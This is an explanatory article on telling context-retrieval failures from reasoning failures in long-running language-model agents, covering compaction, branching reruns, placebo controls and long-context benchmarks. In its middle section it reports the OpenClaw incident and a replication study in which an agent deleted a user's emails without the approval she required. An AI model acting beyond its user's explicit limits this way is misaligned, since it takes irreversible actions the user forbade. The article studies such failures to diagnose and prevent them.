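# Separating Context-Retrieval Failures from Reasoning Failures in Long-Horizon Language-Model Agents

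## Where a long agent run can lose a fact

A language-model agent is a program that works on a task by repeatedly calling a language model and carrying out the actions the model requests. Some agents, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, write code, while others search the web, sort an inbox or book travel. A run can last for hours and take hundreds of steps, and late in a run the agent sometimes acts against something the user said or a tool returned much earlier. The model may not have recovered the fact when it made the decision, or it may have had the fact and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The final error often looks the same either way, so to find the cause, researchers change what the model receives and run the agent again.

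### The agent loop

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic design that most popular agents share, using Codex as its example. A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces another sequence. The agent has to assemble the complete input for every call. That input starts with a system prompt (a fixed block of instructions) and a list of tools, followed by the user's request. Tools are functions the agent can run for the model, such as reading a file or searching for flights. The model replies with text, often reasoning about what to do next, and a request to use a tool. The agent runs the tool, adds the reply and the tool's result to its record, and calls the model again with the longer record. This repeats until a reply contains no tool request.

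Tirmazi and colleagues work through a session in which a user asks Codex to fix an error in main.py. The model requests the file, locates the error on line 42, sends a patch, and then requests a test run. The test output is so long that the next call would contain more text than the model can use effectively.

A trajectory is the ordered record of reasoning, actions and tool results in one run. The context is the text the model receives at a given step. The two are practically the same in a short run. They differ in long runs because every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens per call, while a trajectory can grow without limit. Some windows now hold a million tokens, but runs have also become long. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a run of ProgramBench, a test in which the agent rebuilds a piece of software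 from scratch, produces several hundred thousand tokens on average. Many models have context windows too small to hold that many tokens.

When the context nears the limit, usually at 90 to 95 per cent of the window, the agent performs compaction, which replaces older history with a shorter version, usually a summary the model writes itself. Some agents also clear out old tool results or drop the oldest messages. The full trajectory normally stays in storage, but the model no longer receives it, and going back to it at every call would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that condensing an 800,000-token history into 100,000 tokens with Claude Fable 5 costs about 13 dollars and takes about 26 minutes for one query. Agents therefore carry the summary forward, and the next compaction summarises the summary. A coding agent can reread its own files to recover much of what a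 summary leaves out. But as Salle and colleagues point out, an instruction that the user typed once exists only in the context, so the agent can't recover it from the project's files.

### The stages of a fact's use

In a hypothetical example, a company uses an agent to book travel, and at step 4 the user writes that any fare above 400 euros needs approval. The agent then spends dozens of steps on dates, hotels, baggage rules and a connection that no longer runs. At step 70 it books a flight for 520 euros without asking for approval.

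To prevent that booking, the rule has to enter the trajectory and stay in the context until step 70. The model then has to retrieve the rule when it evaluates the fare, apply it correctly to the price, and take the right action. Each of these stages can fail.

A fact must enter the trajectory before the agent can lose it. If the 400-euro limit was in a policy document that the agent never opened, the agent failed to gather information, and its memory and inference are not at fault. In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) call such failures "incomplete" and separate them from "overlooked" ones, in which the information is in the context but the action contradicts it. They sampled 30 failed runs of GPT-5-mini on each of two test suites. On AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email and payments, 11 failures were incomplete, 10 were overlooked, and 9 fell into a residual class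 that includes faulty logic. On ALFWorld, a household game played in text, 8 were incomplete and 20 were overlooked. The ALFWorld counts should be read with some caution because a string-matching script assigned the labels. It counts a run as overlooked if, for example, the agent saw the object it needed but never picked it up, which could happen for many reasons.

Even after the rule enters the trajectory, the agent can lose it. A fact is lost when the agent once had it but it is no longer in the context because the agent cut or summarised the history. A researcher who has saved the exact input for step 70 can usually tell whether the rule was lost, because they can look for it there. This is harder to judge when a summary keeps a weakened version, such as "the user prefers cheaper fares", from which nobody could work out that the agent has to ask.

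If the rule is still in the context, the model has to find it among everything else there. This is in-context retrieval, the model's recovery of a fact from text already in its context. It happens inside the computation that produces the next token, and no log records it. The literature on agent memory also uses "retrieval" for searching a database outside the model. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) compares systems that store material from earlier interactions in such a database and search it when a question arrives, by keyword, by numerical similarity of meaning, or by both. Average accuracy ranged from 57.1 to 77.2 per cent depending on the search method. One can check whether the search returned the right record, but the record then enters the context and the model still has to find the fact there, so an agent with an external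 memory can fail at either step.

An unused fact is one that is in the context but that the agent's action ignores or contradicts. The term describes what an observer can see without specifying the cause. A retrieval failure is an error that occurs because the agent did not recover a fact it needed, and that would disappear if the fact were easy to reach. Either a lost fact or a fact that goes unnoticed in the context can cause one. A reasoning failure is an error that persists when the needed facts are in plain view, because the model draws the wrong conclusion or action from them. Both definitions depend on what would happen under different conditions, so a single run cannot establish which one applies.

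Papers draw the lines between these failures in different places, so a published share of "reasoning failures" means little without the definition behind it. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has one category for essential information missing from the model's input and another for relevant history that the agent overlooks. These fit the split between absent and unused facts quite well, but the paper classifies both as "reasoning". *Chain-of-Memory* (2026) attributes 74.6 per cent of 118 errors on a test of conversational memory to reasoning failures, and its definition includes cases where the model has the context but does not extract the information from it. Some of those errors might well disappear if the model were given the fact directly.

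### Three histories of the same booking

The 520-euro booking could have happened this way. At step 50, the context fills up and the model writes a summary that includes the destination, dates, hotel and a shortlist of flights but omits the approval rule. At step 70, the model receives a suitable flight and an instruction to complete the trip, and booking is reasonable given the text in its context.

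In another version of the run, the context is never compacted. The user's message from step 4 is still there word for word, followed by 65 steps of search results and confirmations. At step 70, the model reasons about arrival times and baggage but doesn't consider approval. If the user had repeated the rule at step 69, the agent would have asked for approval.

In another possible run, the model quotes the 400-euro limit in its reasoning at step 70, but divides the 520-euro return fare by two and concludes that each flight costs 260 euros and needs no approval. Repeating the rule at step 69 would change nothing, since the model already had it.

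In all three cases, the company's records show one ticket for 520 euros and no request for approval. A full transcript with the model's reasoning would show the division error. It would be less useful for telling whether a model that never mentions the rule failed to recover it or recovered it without writing it down.

It can be hard to tell afterwards whether an agent lost a fact or had it and didn't use it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails for deletion and to wait for her approval before acting. It started deleting them in bulk. Yue's explanation, quoted in Willison (2026), is that her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. When she asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it answered "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", according to the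 Hindustan Times report *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. The reply sounds as if the agent had the instruction and didn't use it, but it is poor evidence either way, because Yue had restated the rule in her question. The model therefore had the rule in its context when it answered, whether or not it did while deleting the emails.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, turned the incident into an experiment with 100 sessions of an agent built on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the rule. But the summary dropped the rule in 75 sessions overall, and in 47 of them the agent still deleted nothing. When the experimenters restated the rule in the first message after compaction,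 13 sessions still ended in unapproved deletions. Losing the rule made the error much more likely, but since the agent sometimes made the same error with the rule in its context, finding that a fact was missing doesn't prove that its absence caused the error.

### Why the cause decides the repair

A company that only wants to stop expensive bookings can make the booking tool refuse any fare above 400 euros without an approval code. That would work in all three histories without a diagnosis. But most of what an agent has to remember can't be reduced to a number that a program can test, and in those cases the repair depends on the cause.

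If the summary dropped the rule, the fix is better compaction or a separate list of standing instructions that compaction leaves alone. A more capable model wouldn't help, because the rule is missing from its input, unless it guesses that companies tend to have such rules and asks. If the rule was present but the model did not retrieve it, restating it close to the decision or removing irrelevant text should help. If the model halved the fare, it had the rule but reasoned incorrectly from it, so better memory wouldn't help. The company needs a model that reasons better or a rule that specifies "total price of the booking".

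Jiang and colleagues offer some evidence that the choice matters in practice. They tested Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its proposed action without obtaining any new facts. With GPT-5-mini, it lowered the share of completed tasks from 63.7 to 60.1 per cent on AppWorld's normal tasks and from 70.6 to 62.4 per cent on ALFWorld. Their own method pauses the agent before it changes anything in its environment, shows it relevant evidence from the trajectory again and looks up what is missing. This raised completion to 78.0 per cent on both. They conclude that agents fail mainly because they don't ground their actions in available facts, not because they reason poorly. The contrast is suggestive, but their method also adds a second agent, which can block actions on AppWorld, and many more model calls, so the gain does not come from better access to facts alone. With Claude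 Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, the gain on AppWorld's normal tasks was only 4.2 percentage points.

### Execution failure

Dividing errors into retrieval and reasoning failures leaves out execution failures, in which the agent knows the facts and understands what to do but slips while doing it, usually in one of many repeated steps. Suppose the travel agent has already handled a dozen bookings in the same run, comparing each fare with the limit and asking for approval whenever it should. On the next one, it writes that 520 euros needs approval, then issues the booking command without asking.

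*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) isolates this kind of error with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The context contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model receives a word and has to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Even so, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake when it answered directly.

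Small error rates add up quickly. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and never corrects itself, it completes *t* steps without error with probability *p*^*t*. The length at which its success rate falls to *s* is then

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

With *p* = 0.99 and *s* = 0.5 this gives 69 steps, so an agent with 99 per cent accuracy at each step would fail slightly more than half of all 70-step runs. With *p* = 0.999 it gives about 693 steps. Sinha and colleagues use the formula as an illustration and show that real models depart from it. When they planted wrong totals in the history, models made more mistakes at later turns, an effect they call self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. Such "thinking" models can also carry out many more steps: GPT-5 completed 2,176 in a single turn at an accuracy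 of at least 80 per cent. Slips on this task are therefore much less of a problem for strong reasoning models, but keeping a running total is much simpler than most of what agents do.

These errors are hard to separate from retrieval failures. Every step of the adding task includes a lookup in the context, so a wrong total may come from a misread number as easily as from bad addition. Sinha and colleagues tested the two operations separately and found models much more accurate at each alone, which suggests that chaining causes a good part of the errors. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), a test of agents under growing contexts, an agent retrieved a vibration reading of 1.61 and later, handling the same data, recorded it as 2.46. This could be classed as a copying error or as a second retrieval that failed.

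Execution failures also complicate the obvious test for telling retrieval failures from reasoning failures. Suppose a researcher restates the approval rule just before step 70 and the agent still books the flight. The agent may have reasoned badly with the rule in view, but if it slips on one booking in twenty, it may just have slipped again. The original error may also have been a slip that would have disappeared on a second attempt without the reminder. Telling the difference takes many attempts from the same point, because a misreading of the rule should recur in most of them, while a slip should occur at a low and roughly steady rate.

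## Rerunning a failed run with one thing changed

To find out whether the travel agent missed the 400-euro rule at step 70 or had it and misapplied it, a researcher can save the run at the end of step 69 and continue it from there many times. Each continuation is a branch. The researcher changes one thing in the context of some branches, such as adding the rule again, and leaves the others unchanged. If the agent asks for approval much more often when the rule is added again, the addition is the likely reason, because all the branches share the same first 69 steps.

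Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that attributing an agent's failure to its history requires a test of this kind. A person or language model labeling finished transcripts can't tell what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. Such tests are still rare. When two language-model coders classified 41 papers on agent failure for the study, one found a single paper that restored a working intermediate state and continued the same agent, and the other found three.

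### Rescues and harms

Let Y be 1 if the agent asks for approval before booking and 0 if it doesn't. For one run, the effect of adding the rule is

effect = Y(treated) − Y(untreated).

Statisticians call the two values potential outcomes. An ordinary run shows only one of them, because the agent either receives the reminder or doesn't, while branching shows both from the same starting point.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, split this effect into two parts. A rescue is a failure that the change turns into a success, so the rescue indicator is 1 when Y(untreated) = 0 and Y(treated) = 1, and 0 otherwise. A harm is a success that the change turns into a failure, so the harm indicator is 1 when Y(untreated) = 1 and Y(treated) = 0, and 0 otherwise. If both branches succeed or both fail, the two indicators and the effect are all zero. For every run, then,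 the effect equals the rescue indicator minus the harm indicator, and averaging over many runs gives

average effect = rescue rate − harm rate.

A change that rescues 30 runs in 100 and harms 10 has the same average effect, 20 percentage points, as one that rescues 20 and harms none. The difference matters to anyone who plans to apply the change to every run. When Xiao and colleagues gave a household-game agent an up-to-date view of its surroundings after an outdated observation, the change rescued 17 of 106 tasks and harmed 10, an average gain of 6.6 percentage points.

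The effect also depends on the point where the researcher saved the run. In *When to Forget*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the same block of history with the same summary at two points in one run. The agent failed every time it was rerun from step 15 but recovered when rerun from step 27.

### What each cause predicts

The definitions of retrieval and reasoning failure lead to different predictions about how the branches will behave. The table lists these predictions for pure cases, in which only one thing is wrong with the run and each change affects only its target.

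| Change to the context | Pure retrieval failure | Pure reasoning failure |
|---|---|---|
| Move the rule close to the decision | More successes, because the rule is easier to find | No difference |
| Shorten the history but keep the rule | More successes, if the surrounding text was hiding the rule | No difference |
| Re-supply the rule just before the decision | More successes | No difference |
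| Supply the correct inference: "This booking costs 520 euros in total, so it needs approval" | More successes, because the model no longer has to find the rule | More successes |

Stating the conclusion for the agent helps whether it lost the rule or reasoned badly from it, so this rerun alone can't separate the two causes. Comparing it with a rerun that only repeats the rule helps. If repeating the rule changes nothing but stating the conclusion fixes the booking, the model had the rule and reasoned badly from it. If the agent still books without asking after it receives the conclusion, an execution failure becomes more likely.

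A researcher can move the rule or shorten the history around it only if the rule is still in the context. If compaction dropped the rule, the researcher has to put it back.

Few changes affect only their target. Shortening the history also removes irrelevant prices and dates that could confuse the model, so it could fix a reasoning failure. Moving the rule out of the user's original message may separate it from the words that explained what it applied to. If a run needs both the fact and better reasoning, it may still fail when only one is fixed.

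### Restoring the run

A branch has to start with the same context and the same environment as the original run. Suppose the first branch books the 520-euro flight. If the researcher then resets only the context, the agent in the second branch finds a ticket already in the account. If the researcher cancels the ticket but keeps the context, the agent has a record of buying it.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a checkpoint as the agent's context together with the state of its environment at the same moment. The system restores the files in the agent's workspace. It can't undo network requests, calls to outside services or changes in programs that run elsewhere, so an experiment on a real booking site would need a simulated copy.

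Another method rebuilds the state by replaying the run. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) restart the agent system, intercept each call to a model or tool, check that it matches the recorded call, and return the recorded response. At the chosen step, they apply the change and let the system run live. They tested this on 536 failed web tasks. The same failure recurred 67.97 per cent of the time when they reran a task from the beginning, and 80.78 per cent of the time when they held the steps before the error fixed. Most of the replayed stretches were only two or three recorded events long, and the advantage was larger for longer ones. Live steps still introduced differences. In one case, Wikipedia had answered a request normally in the original run but rejected it during the replay because of too many requests.

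Restoring a saved state exactly may not reproduce the original run, because the saved data can be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from simulated planning tasks in which tools sometimes fail at random, then continued each state with a fixed script so that no model could add variation. Five restored copies of a state always behaved identically to one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved data lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decides which calls fail. Once the researchers saved and restored that position, the continuations from all 24 states matched the original.

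Continuing one restored copy with nothing changed, then comparing it with what the original run did next, shows whether the copy is faithful. Comparing restored copies only with each other would have missed the mismatch. If every branch starts from the same imperfect copy, a comparison between branches is still valid, but it may no longer apply to the run that failed. It is unclear how much this matters for real agents. The script retried failed calls until they worked, so none of the differences changed the final score, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure the effect on an agent driven by a model.

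Restoring the environment also limits which edits make sense. If the agent entered on the airline's form at step 60 that no approval was necessary, a researcher who corrects the agent's history at step 69 but leaves the form alone creates a situation that could not have arisen. The researcher has to either start the branch before step 60 or correct the form too.

### Repeated branches and the no-change rerun

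Two branches with identical contexts can still end differently, because a language model usually draws each token at random from a set of likely ones. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero doesn't make a hosted model fully repeatable. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, attributes the remaining variation to arithmetic rounding and to the way providers process many users' requests together. A fixed seed, the number that starts the random sequence, may not help either. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, and none of the four repeats they could compare reproduced the original reply, whereas all 34 calls did on a system they controlled.

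The outcome of a branch is better treated as a probability than as a fixed value. The researcher estimates it by running two arms, one of many branches with the change and one of many without it. Both arms go through the same saving, restoring and continuing. Shah calls the no-change rerun the null intervention, since it draws the same decision again from the same model without changing anything. It is the proper baseline because the recorded failure is only one draw. Comparing 20 changed branches with that one failure would attribute to the change every success that would have happened anyway.

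Rerunning from a given step also resamples every later step, so an early step can appear to cause a failure that a later step decided. If the researcher restarted the travel run at step 20, the agent might choose a cheaper flight and never need approval. Shah identifies the decisive step as the latest one at which resampling the decision still changes the outcome. To test whether the agent used a particular fact, the researcher should branch just before the decision that required it.

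### Choosing only failed runs

Researchers naturally start with the runs that failed, but if those failures were partly due to chance, a rerun will often succeed without any repair. Suppose the travel agent asks for approval 20 per cent of the time, by chance. In 100 runs, about 20 succeed and 80 fail. If the researcher reruns only the 80 failures with nothing changed, about 16 will succeed, and it will look as if one failure in five has been fixed. If the researcher had also rerun the 20 successes, about 16 of them would have failed, and the overall success rate would still be 20 per cent.

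Luan and colleagues found the same effect in practice. They gave each of their 536 failed tasks up to three fresh attempts. Plain reruns solved 6.90 per cent of them, asking the system to reflect on its mistakes solved 4.29 per cent, and adding a separate critic solved 3.73 per cent. Without the plain reruns for comparison, either method would have looked mildly useful. They also repeated 54 successful runs three times each. Of those 162 attempts, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once.

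Some of the apparent repairs did not fix the original problem. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, and the pages the system retrieved lacked the necessary records. A plain rerun produced an answer of 30 per cent, which the automatic grader accepted, although the system reported relying on general historical patterns.

Screening out unstable failures reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) kept only failures that rarely recovered in a trial replay. When they restarted those runs at random steps with the agent's own action, the runs still succeeded 27.7 per cent of the time, so they subtract the result of a no-change rerun from every score.

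Another reason to include runs that were already succeeding is that they can show whether the change does harm. A run that would have failed anyway can't be harmed, so a sample of only stable failures would reveal only the runs that the change fixes. For example, a reminder about approval might make the agent ask for permission on 90-euro fares too, which would show up only in runs with cheap fares.

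### Placebos

Adding the rule at step 69 also lengthens the context, puts a new user message just before the decision, and interrupts the agent's sequence of tool calls. Any of these might affect what the agent does. A placebo is a change that resembles the treatment in length, position and form but lacks the needed fact, so comparing the two removes the effects they share.

Length is the easiest feature of the replaced text to match. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaces a model's earlier replies with a short neutral text to examine how they influence its later ones. Because this also shortens the conversation, another condition repeats the neutral text until it matches the original reply's word count. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) applies a similar control to small models that repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. Its main estimate, on a logarithmic scale, was 14.50 when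 the failure message was compared with a short neutral message and 16.64 when it was compared with a neutral message padded to the same length, so the extra length did not produce the effect.

In other experiments, the placebo produces much of the effect. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) tests models that read a set of proposed solutions, about 18,700 tokens in all, and then give a final answer. They did worse than models that solved the problem afresh. A placebo of similar length, made up of solutions to unrelated problems, caused much of the same loss, and the remaining difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The experiment therefore doesn't show that wrong solutions misled the models.

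That placebo also affected the models' answers. Of 192 wrong answers the models gave after reading unrelated solutions, 104 matched an answer from one of those solutions. Irrelevant text can introduce errors, which makes a treatment look better by comparison. In *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?*, Liu (2026) found that when irrelevant material replaced real task information in an agent's notes, the agent made 57 per cent more tool calls to look things up, while the share of tasks it completed did not change significantly. This compares irrelevant notes with useful ones, so the agent could have made more calls because it lost useful text, because the irrelevant text disturbed it, or both. An experiment therefore needs an unchanged arm alongside the placebo, and it should record what the agent does as well as whether it finishes.

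The apparent source of a message can also affect how a model responds to it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which the same wrong claim appeared either as the model's own thought or as text from a user, a tool or a memory. Changing only the source raised the rate at which models explicitly corrected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points. If the researcher supplies the approval rule again as a user message, the placebo should be a user message too.

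### The travel booking with 20 branches per arm

Suppose the user's message from step 4 is still in the context word for word. The researcher saves the run at the end of step 69 and starts 60 branches, 20 in each of three arms. One arm continues unchanged. In the placebo arm, the user adds "All times in the itinerary are local." In the treated arm, the user adds "Any fare above 400 euros needs approval." A branch counts as a success if the agent asks for approval before it books the 520-euro flight.

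With invented results, the unchanged arm has 4 successes, the placebo arm 5 and the treated arm 15. The effect over placebo is

15/20 − 5/20 = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50,

or 50 percentage points. The usual approximation for the standard error of a difference between two proportions gives

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 20 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 20) ≈ 0.137.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 27 points, from 23 to 77. This approximation is crude for samples this small. Using Wilson intervals, as Luan and colleagues do for their repair rates, gives about 19 to 70. Both intervals are well above zero.

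Smaller effects would be much harder to detect. The placebo arm did 5 points better than the unchanged arm, with an interval of plus or minus 26 points, so there are too few branches to tell whether the placebo was harmless. Narrowing the interval on the main comparison to plus or minus 10 points would take about 144 branches per arm.

More branches from this checkpoint would also not show how the agent handles other bookings. To make a claim about the agent in general, the researcher needs many saved runs and must count each run, with all its branches, as one observation. Xiao and colleagues do this by resampling whole tasks when they calculate their intervals.

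We also can't tell from the totals how many branches the reminder rescued or harmed. Success rose from 20 per cent in the unchanged arm to 75 per cent with the reminder. The reminder could have rescued 55 per cent of branches and harmed none, or rescued 75 per cent and harmed 20 per cent, because the branches in the two arms aren't paired. Xiao and colleagues could count rescues and harms because their agent always chose the most likely token and they treated its continuations as repeatable. For a model that samples at random, the researcher could try to give both branches the same random draws, but Shah notes that this is hard once their contexts differ.

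The invented results would support the claim that repeating the rule helps at this point in this run, but they don't yet show why. The model may have failed to find the rule among 65 steps of search results. Or it may have found the rule but assumed that it no longer mattered until the user repeated it. A sentence about local times would not correct that assumption. A fourth arm, in which the user writes "Check my earlier instructions before you book," could partly separate these explanations. If that worked as well as repeating the rule, the model was able to recover the rule from step 4 and needed only a reminder to look for it.

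## Single-prompt experiments that move the facts or add length

In a single-prompt experiment, the researcher writes the whole input, sends it to the model once and grades the answer. There is no environment to restore, as there is in an agent run, so the researcher can easily move a fact or surround it with thousands of extra words, and repeat the test on hundreds of questions. Such a prompt is a simplified version of step 70 in the travel booking, with the rule early, a long stretch of other text after it, and the decision at the end.

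### Moving the answer among other documents

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on position. It used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and that a Wikipedia paragraph answers. Each prompt contained 10, 20 or 30 short passages followed by the question. One passage contained the answer, and the others were the most relevant passages a search system could find that did not contain it. Reordering the passages could move the answer to any position without changing the length of the prompt or the correct reply.

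Most models did best when the answer came first or last and worst when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1 per cent of the questions correctly from memory and 88.3 per cent when the prompt contained only the passage with the answer. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the worst position, it scored lower than it did with no passages.

This looks like a retrieval failure, because the model could usually answer from the passage alone and moving the passage changed the result. Liu and colleagues checked this with a task that requires only lookup. The prompt listed 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers, and the model was given one identifier and had to return the other in its pair. Claude-1.3 was almost perfect at every length, but GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct again did worst when the relevant pair was in the middle.

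One possible reason is that these models process text from left to right, so when the question comes last, they process every passage before the question. Liu and colleagues therefore put the question both before and after the material. Lookup became nearly perfect, but the pattern on the document questions hardly changed. The late question therefore explains the lookup errors quite well, but something else must have hurt the models when they had to answer from one of many similar passages.

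### Position effects in newer models

The effect can disappear for direct questions about a single fact. McKinnon (2025), in *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, inserted 20 invented exchanges at even intervals into the transcript of the television series *Friends* and put 26 questions about them to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, such as what Monica's favourite ice cream flavour is. The model answered all 26 correctly at each of seven lengths, the longest filling 92 per cent of its window of about a million tokens. The test had only one or two questions per position, so it would miss small differences. The questions also repeat words from the planted dialogue, which makes the right passage easier to find.

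Where position still matters, models often do worst with facts at the beginning of the prompt. *HELMET* (2024), a set of long-context tests, placed facts at six depths in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best when the fact was near the end, and in long prompts they often did better when it was in the middle than at the start. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports the same tendency in large models and measures it as a "recency gap", recall near the question minus recall at the opening. The gap is usually positive, although the paper reports a case where it is negative. This matters for agents because the user's original instructions are normally near the start of the context.

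Training can reduce the weakness in the middle. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracked a base version of Hunyuan-A13B through further training on long texts. In prompts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model at first gave the correct answer an especially low probability when the fact lay between 30 and 80 per cent of the way through. This dip became much smaller with more training.

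The task also affects how accuracy varies with position. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, accuracy was lowest in the middle on tasks about words and paragraphs, but most models did best in the middle when they had to restore a missing sentence. Analysis suggested that they were relying on overlapping words and simple connectors, so their high scores in the middle are weak evidence that they understood the passage.

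*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) argues that a model's poor use of the middle of a prompt does not justify cutting the middle out, because that text may still contain the answer.

### Questions that share few words with the fact

*NoLiMa* (2025) tests models with questions that share as few words as possible with the relevant sentence. For example, a question might ask which character has been to Paris when the text says only that one of them lives beside the Louvre. The model has to connect the Louvre with Paris to recognise the sentence as relevant. An agent deciding on a 520-euro fare faces a similar problem if its instruction is "check with Dana before anything pricey", which shares no words with the decision, rather than "any fare above 400 euros needs approval", which shares several.

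The test first measures a base score on prompts of up to 1,000 tokens, then hides the same facts in longer prompts. At 32,000 tokens, 10 of the 12 models in the original experiment scored below half their base score. GPT-4o, one of the two exceptions, fell from 99.3 to 69.7 per cent.

The online repository for Adobe Research's *NoLiMa* adds results for later models. GPT-4.1 scored 97.0 per cent in short prompts, 79.8 at 32,000 tokens and 64.7 at 128,000. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its thinking mode off, fell from 94.4 per cent in short prompts to 48.4 at 32,000 tokens. The same model, in the same mode, answered all of McKinnon's questions in a prompt almost 30 times as long. The two tests differ in more than word overlap, but the comparison shows that a perfect score on direct questions does not guarantee a high score on less direct ones, even in a much shorter prompt.

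Models that reason at length before answering do better but still lose accuracy. On the ten hardest question-fact pairs, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 100% to 58.5% at 32,000 tokens, and that of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 99.1% to 58.6%.

Adobe Research last updated these results in July 2025, so they can't show how the frontier models of 2026 perform. The 2026 papers that report NoLiMa scores mostly use small models. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 36.7 per cent at 4,000 tokens to 17.2 at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 30.6 to 4.0. *MiniCPM-SALA* (2026) reports a score of 23.86 at 128,000 tokens and presents it as a strength of its model.

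The high base scores show that most of the larger models know the necessary facts about the world and can make the connection in a short text. NoLiMa attributes the fall to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces a new one. It argues that without matching words, attention has more trouble picking out the right sentence as the text grows. The Qwen experiments fit this explanation. With the facts and the question unchanged, adjusting the model's representation of positions to suit the question raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 36.7 to 56.5 per cent at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2 to 29.1 per cent at 32,000.

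But NoLiMa can't cleanly separate retrieval from reasoning, because the model needs to make an inference to find the fact. On the ten hardest pairs, asking Llama 3.3 70B to write out its reasoning raised its score from 55.5 to 73.0 per cent at 4,000 tokens, but only from 8.9 to 10.1 per cent at 32,000. In the longer text, the model may have failed to find the fact, or it may have reasoned less well.

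### Adding length when the model can recite the facts

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate the two. They wanted to know whether a model that can retrieve everything it needs solves a problem as well in a long prompt as in a short one. They split each problem into evidence and a question and put filler between them:

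evidence → filler → question.

The evidence stayed together in one block at the start, where they expected retrieval to be easiest. They built these prompts from four tasks:

- In variable summation, the evidence gives the values of 50 integer variables, and the question asks for the sum of three of them.
- GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. The evidence contains the description and worked reasoning steps, and the question asks for the specific result.
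- MMLU is a multiple-choice exam. The problem description comes first, and the question and its four options come last.
- HumanEval tests programming. The evidence defines a function and describes what it should do, and the final instruction is to write it.

The main experiments used two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (which accepts 128,000 tokens) and Mistral-v0.3-7B-Instruct (32,000 tokens). To measure retrieval, the researchers asked the model, in a separate call, to recite the evidence and the question word for word. Any difference from the original counted as a failure.

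They used three kinds of filler. The first was essays by the investor Paul Graham, whose sentences might distract a model. The second was whitespace, which carries almost no information. The third was masked filler, which the model could not attend to. With masking, the model attended only to the evidence and the question, as in the short prompt, but the evidence and the question were as far apart as they would be with visible filler. In another arrangement, they put whitespace before the evidence, so that the evidence came directly before the question.

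The table shows how much each score changed when Du and colleagues added 30,000 tokens of filler, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Exact recitation, essays between | Accuracy, essays between | Accuracy, whitespace between | Accuracy, masked filler between | Accuracy, whitespace first, evidence next to question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, variable summation | −17.0 | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | −20.0 |
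| Llama, GSM8K | −10.1 | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | −7.1 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.0 | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | −19.4 |
| Llama, HumanEval | −10.8 | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 | −18.3 |
| Mistral, variable summation | −1.0 | −66.0 | −28.0 | −34.0 | −17.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | −10.7 | −34.2 | −30.0 | −15.1 | −7.9 |
| Mistral, MMLU | −28.9 | −20.3 | −14.0 | −11.8 | −10.1 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | +9.5 | −34.8 | −11.0 | −7.9 | −9.8 |

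The most striking result was Mistral's on variable summation. With 30,000 tokens of essays in the prompt, it still recited 99 per cent of the problems exactly, but its accuracy fell from 68 to 2 per cent. Llama recited 97 per cent of the MMLU problems with or without the essays, but its accuracy fell from 63.2 to 39.0 per cent, where guessing scores 25. Much of the loss occurred at shorter lengths, and at 7,500 tokens Llama had already lost 59 of its 96 points on variable summation.

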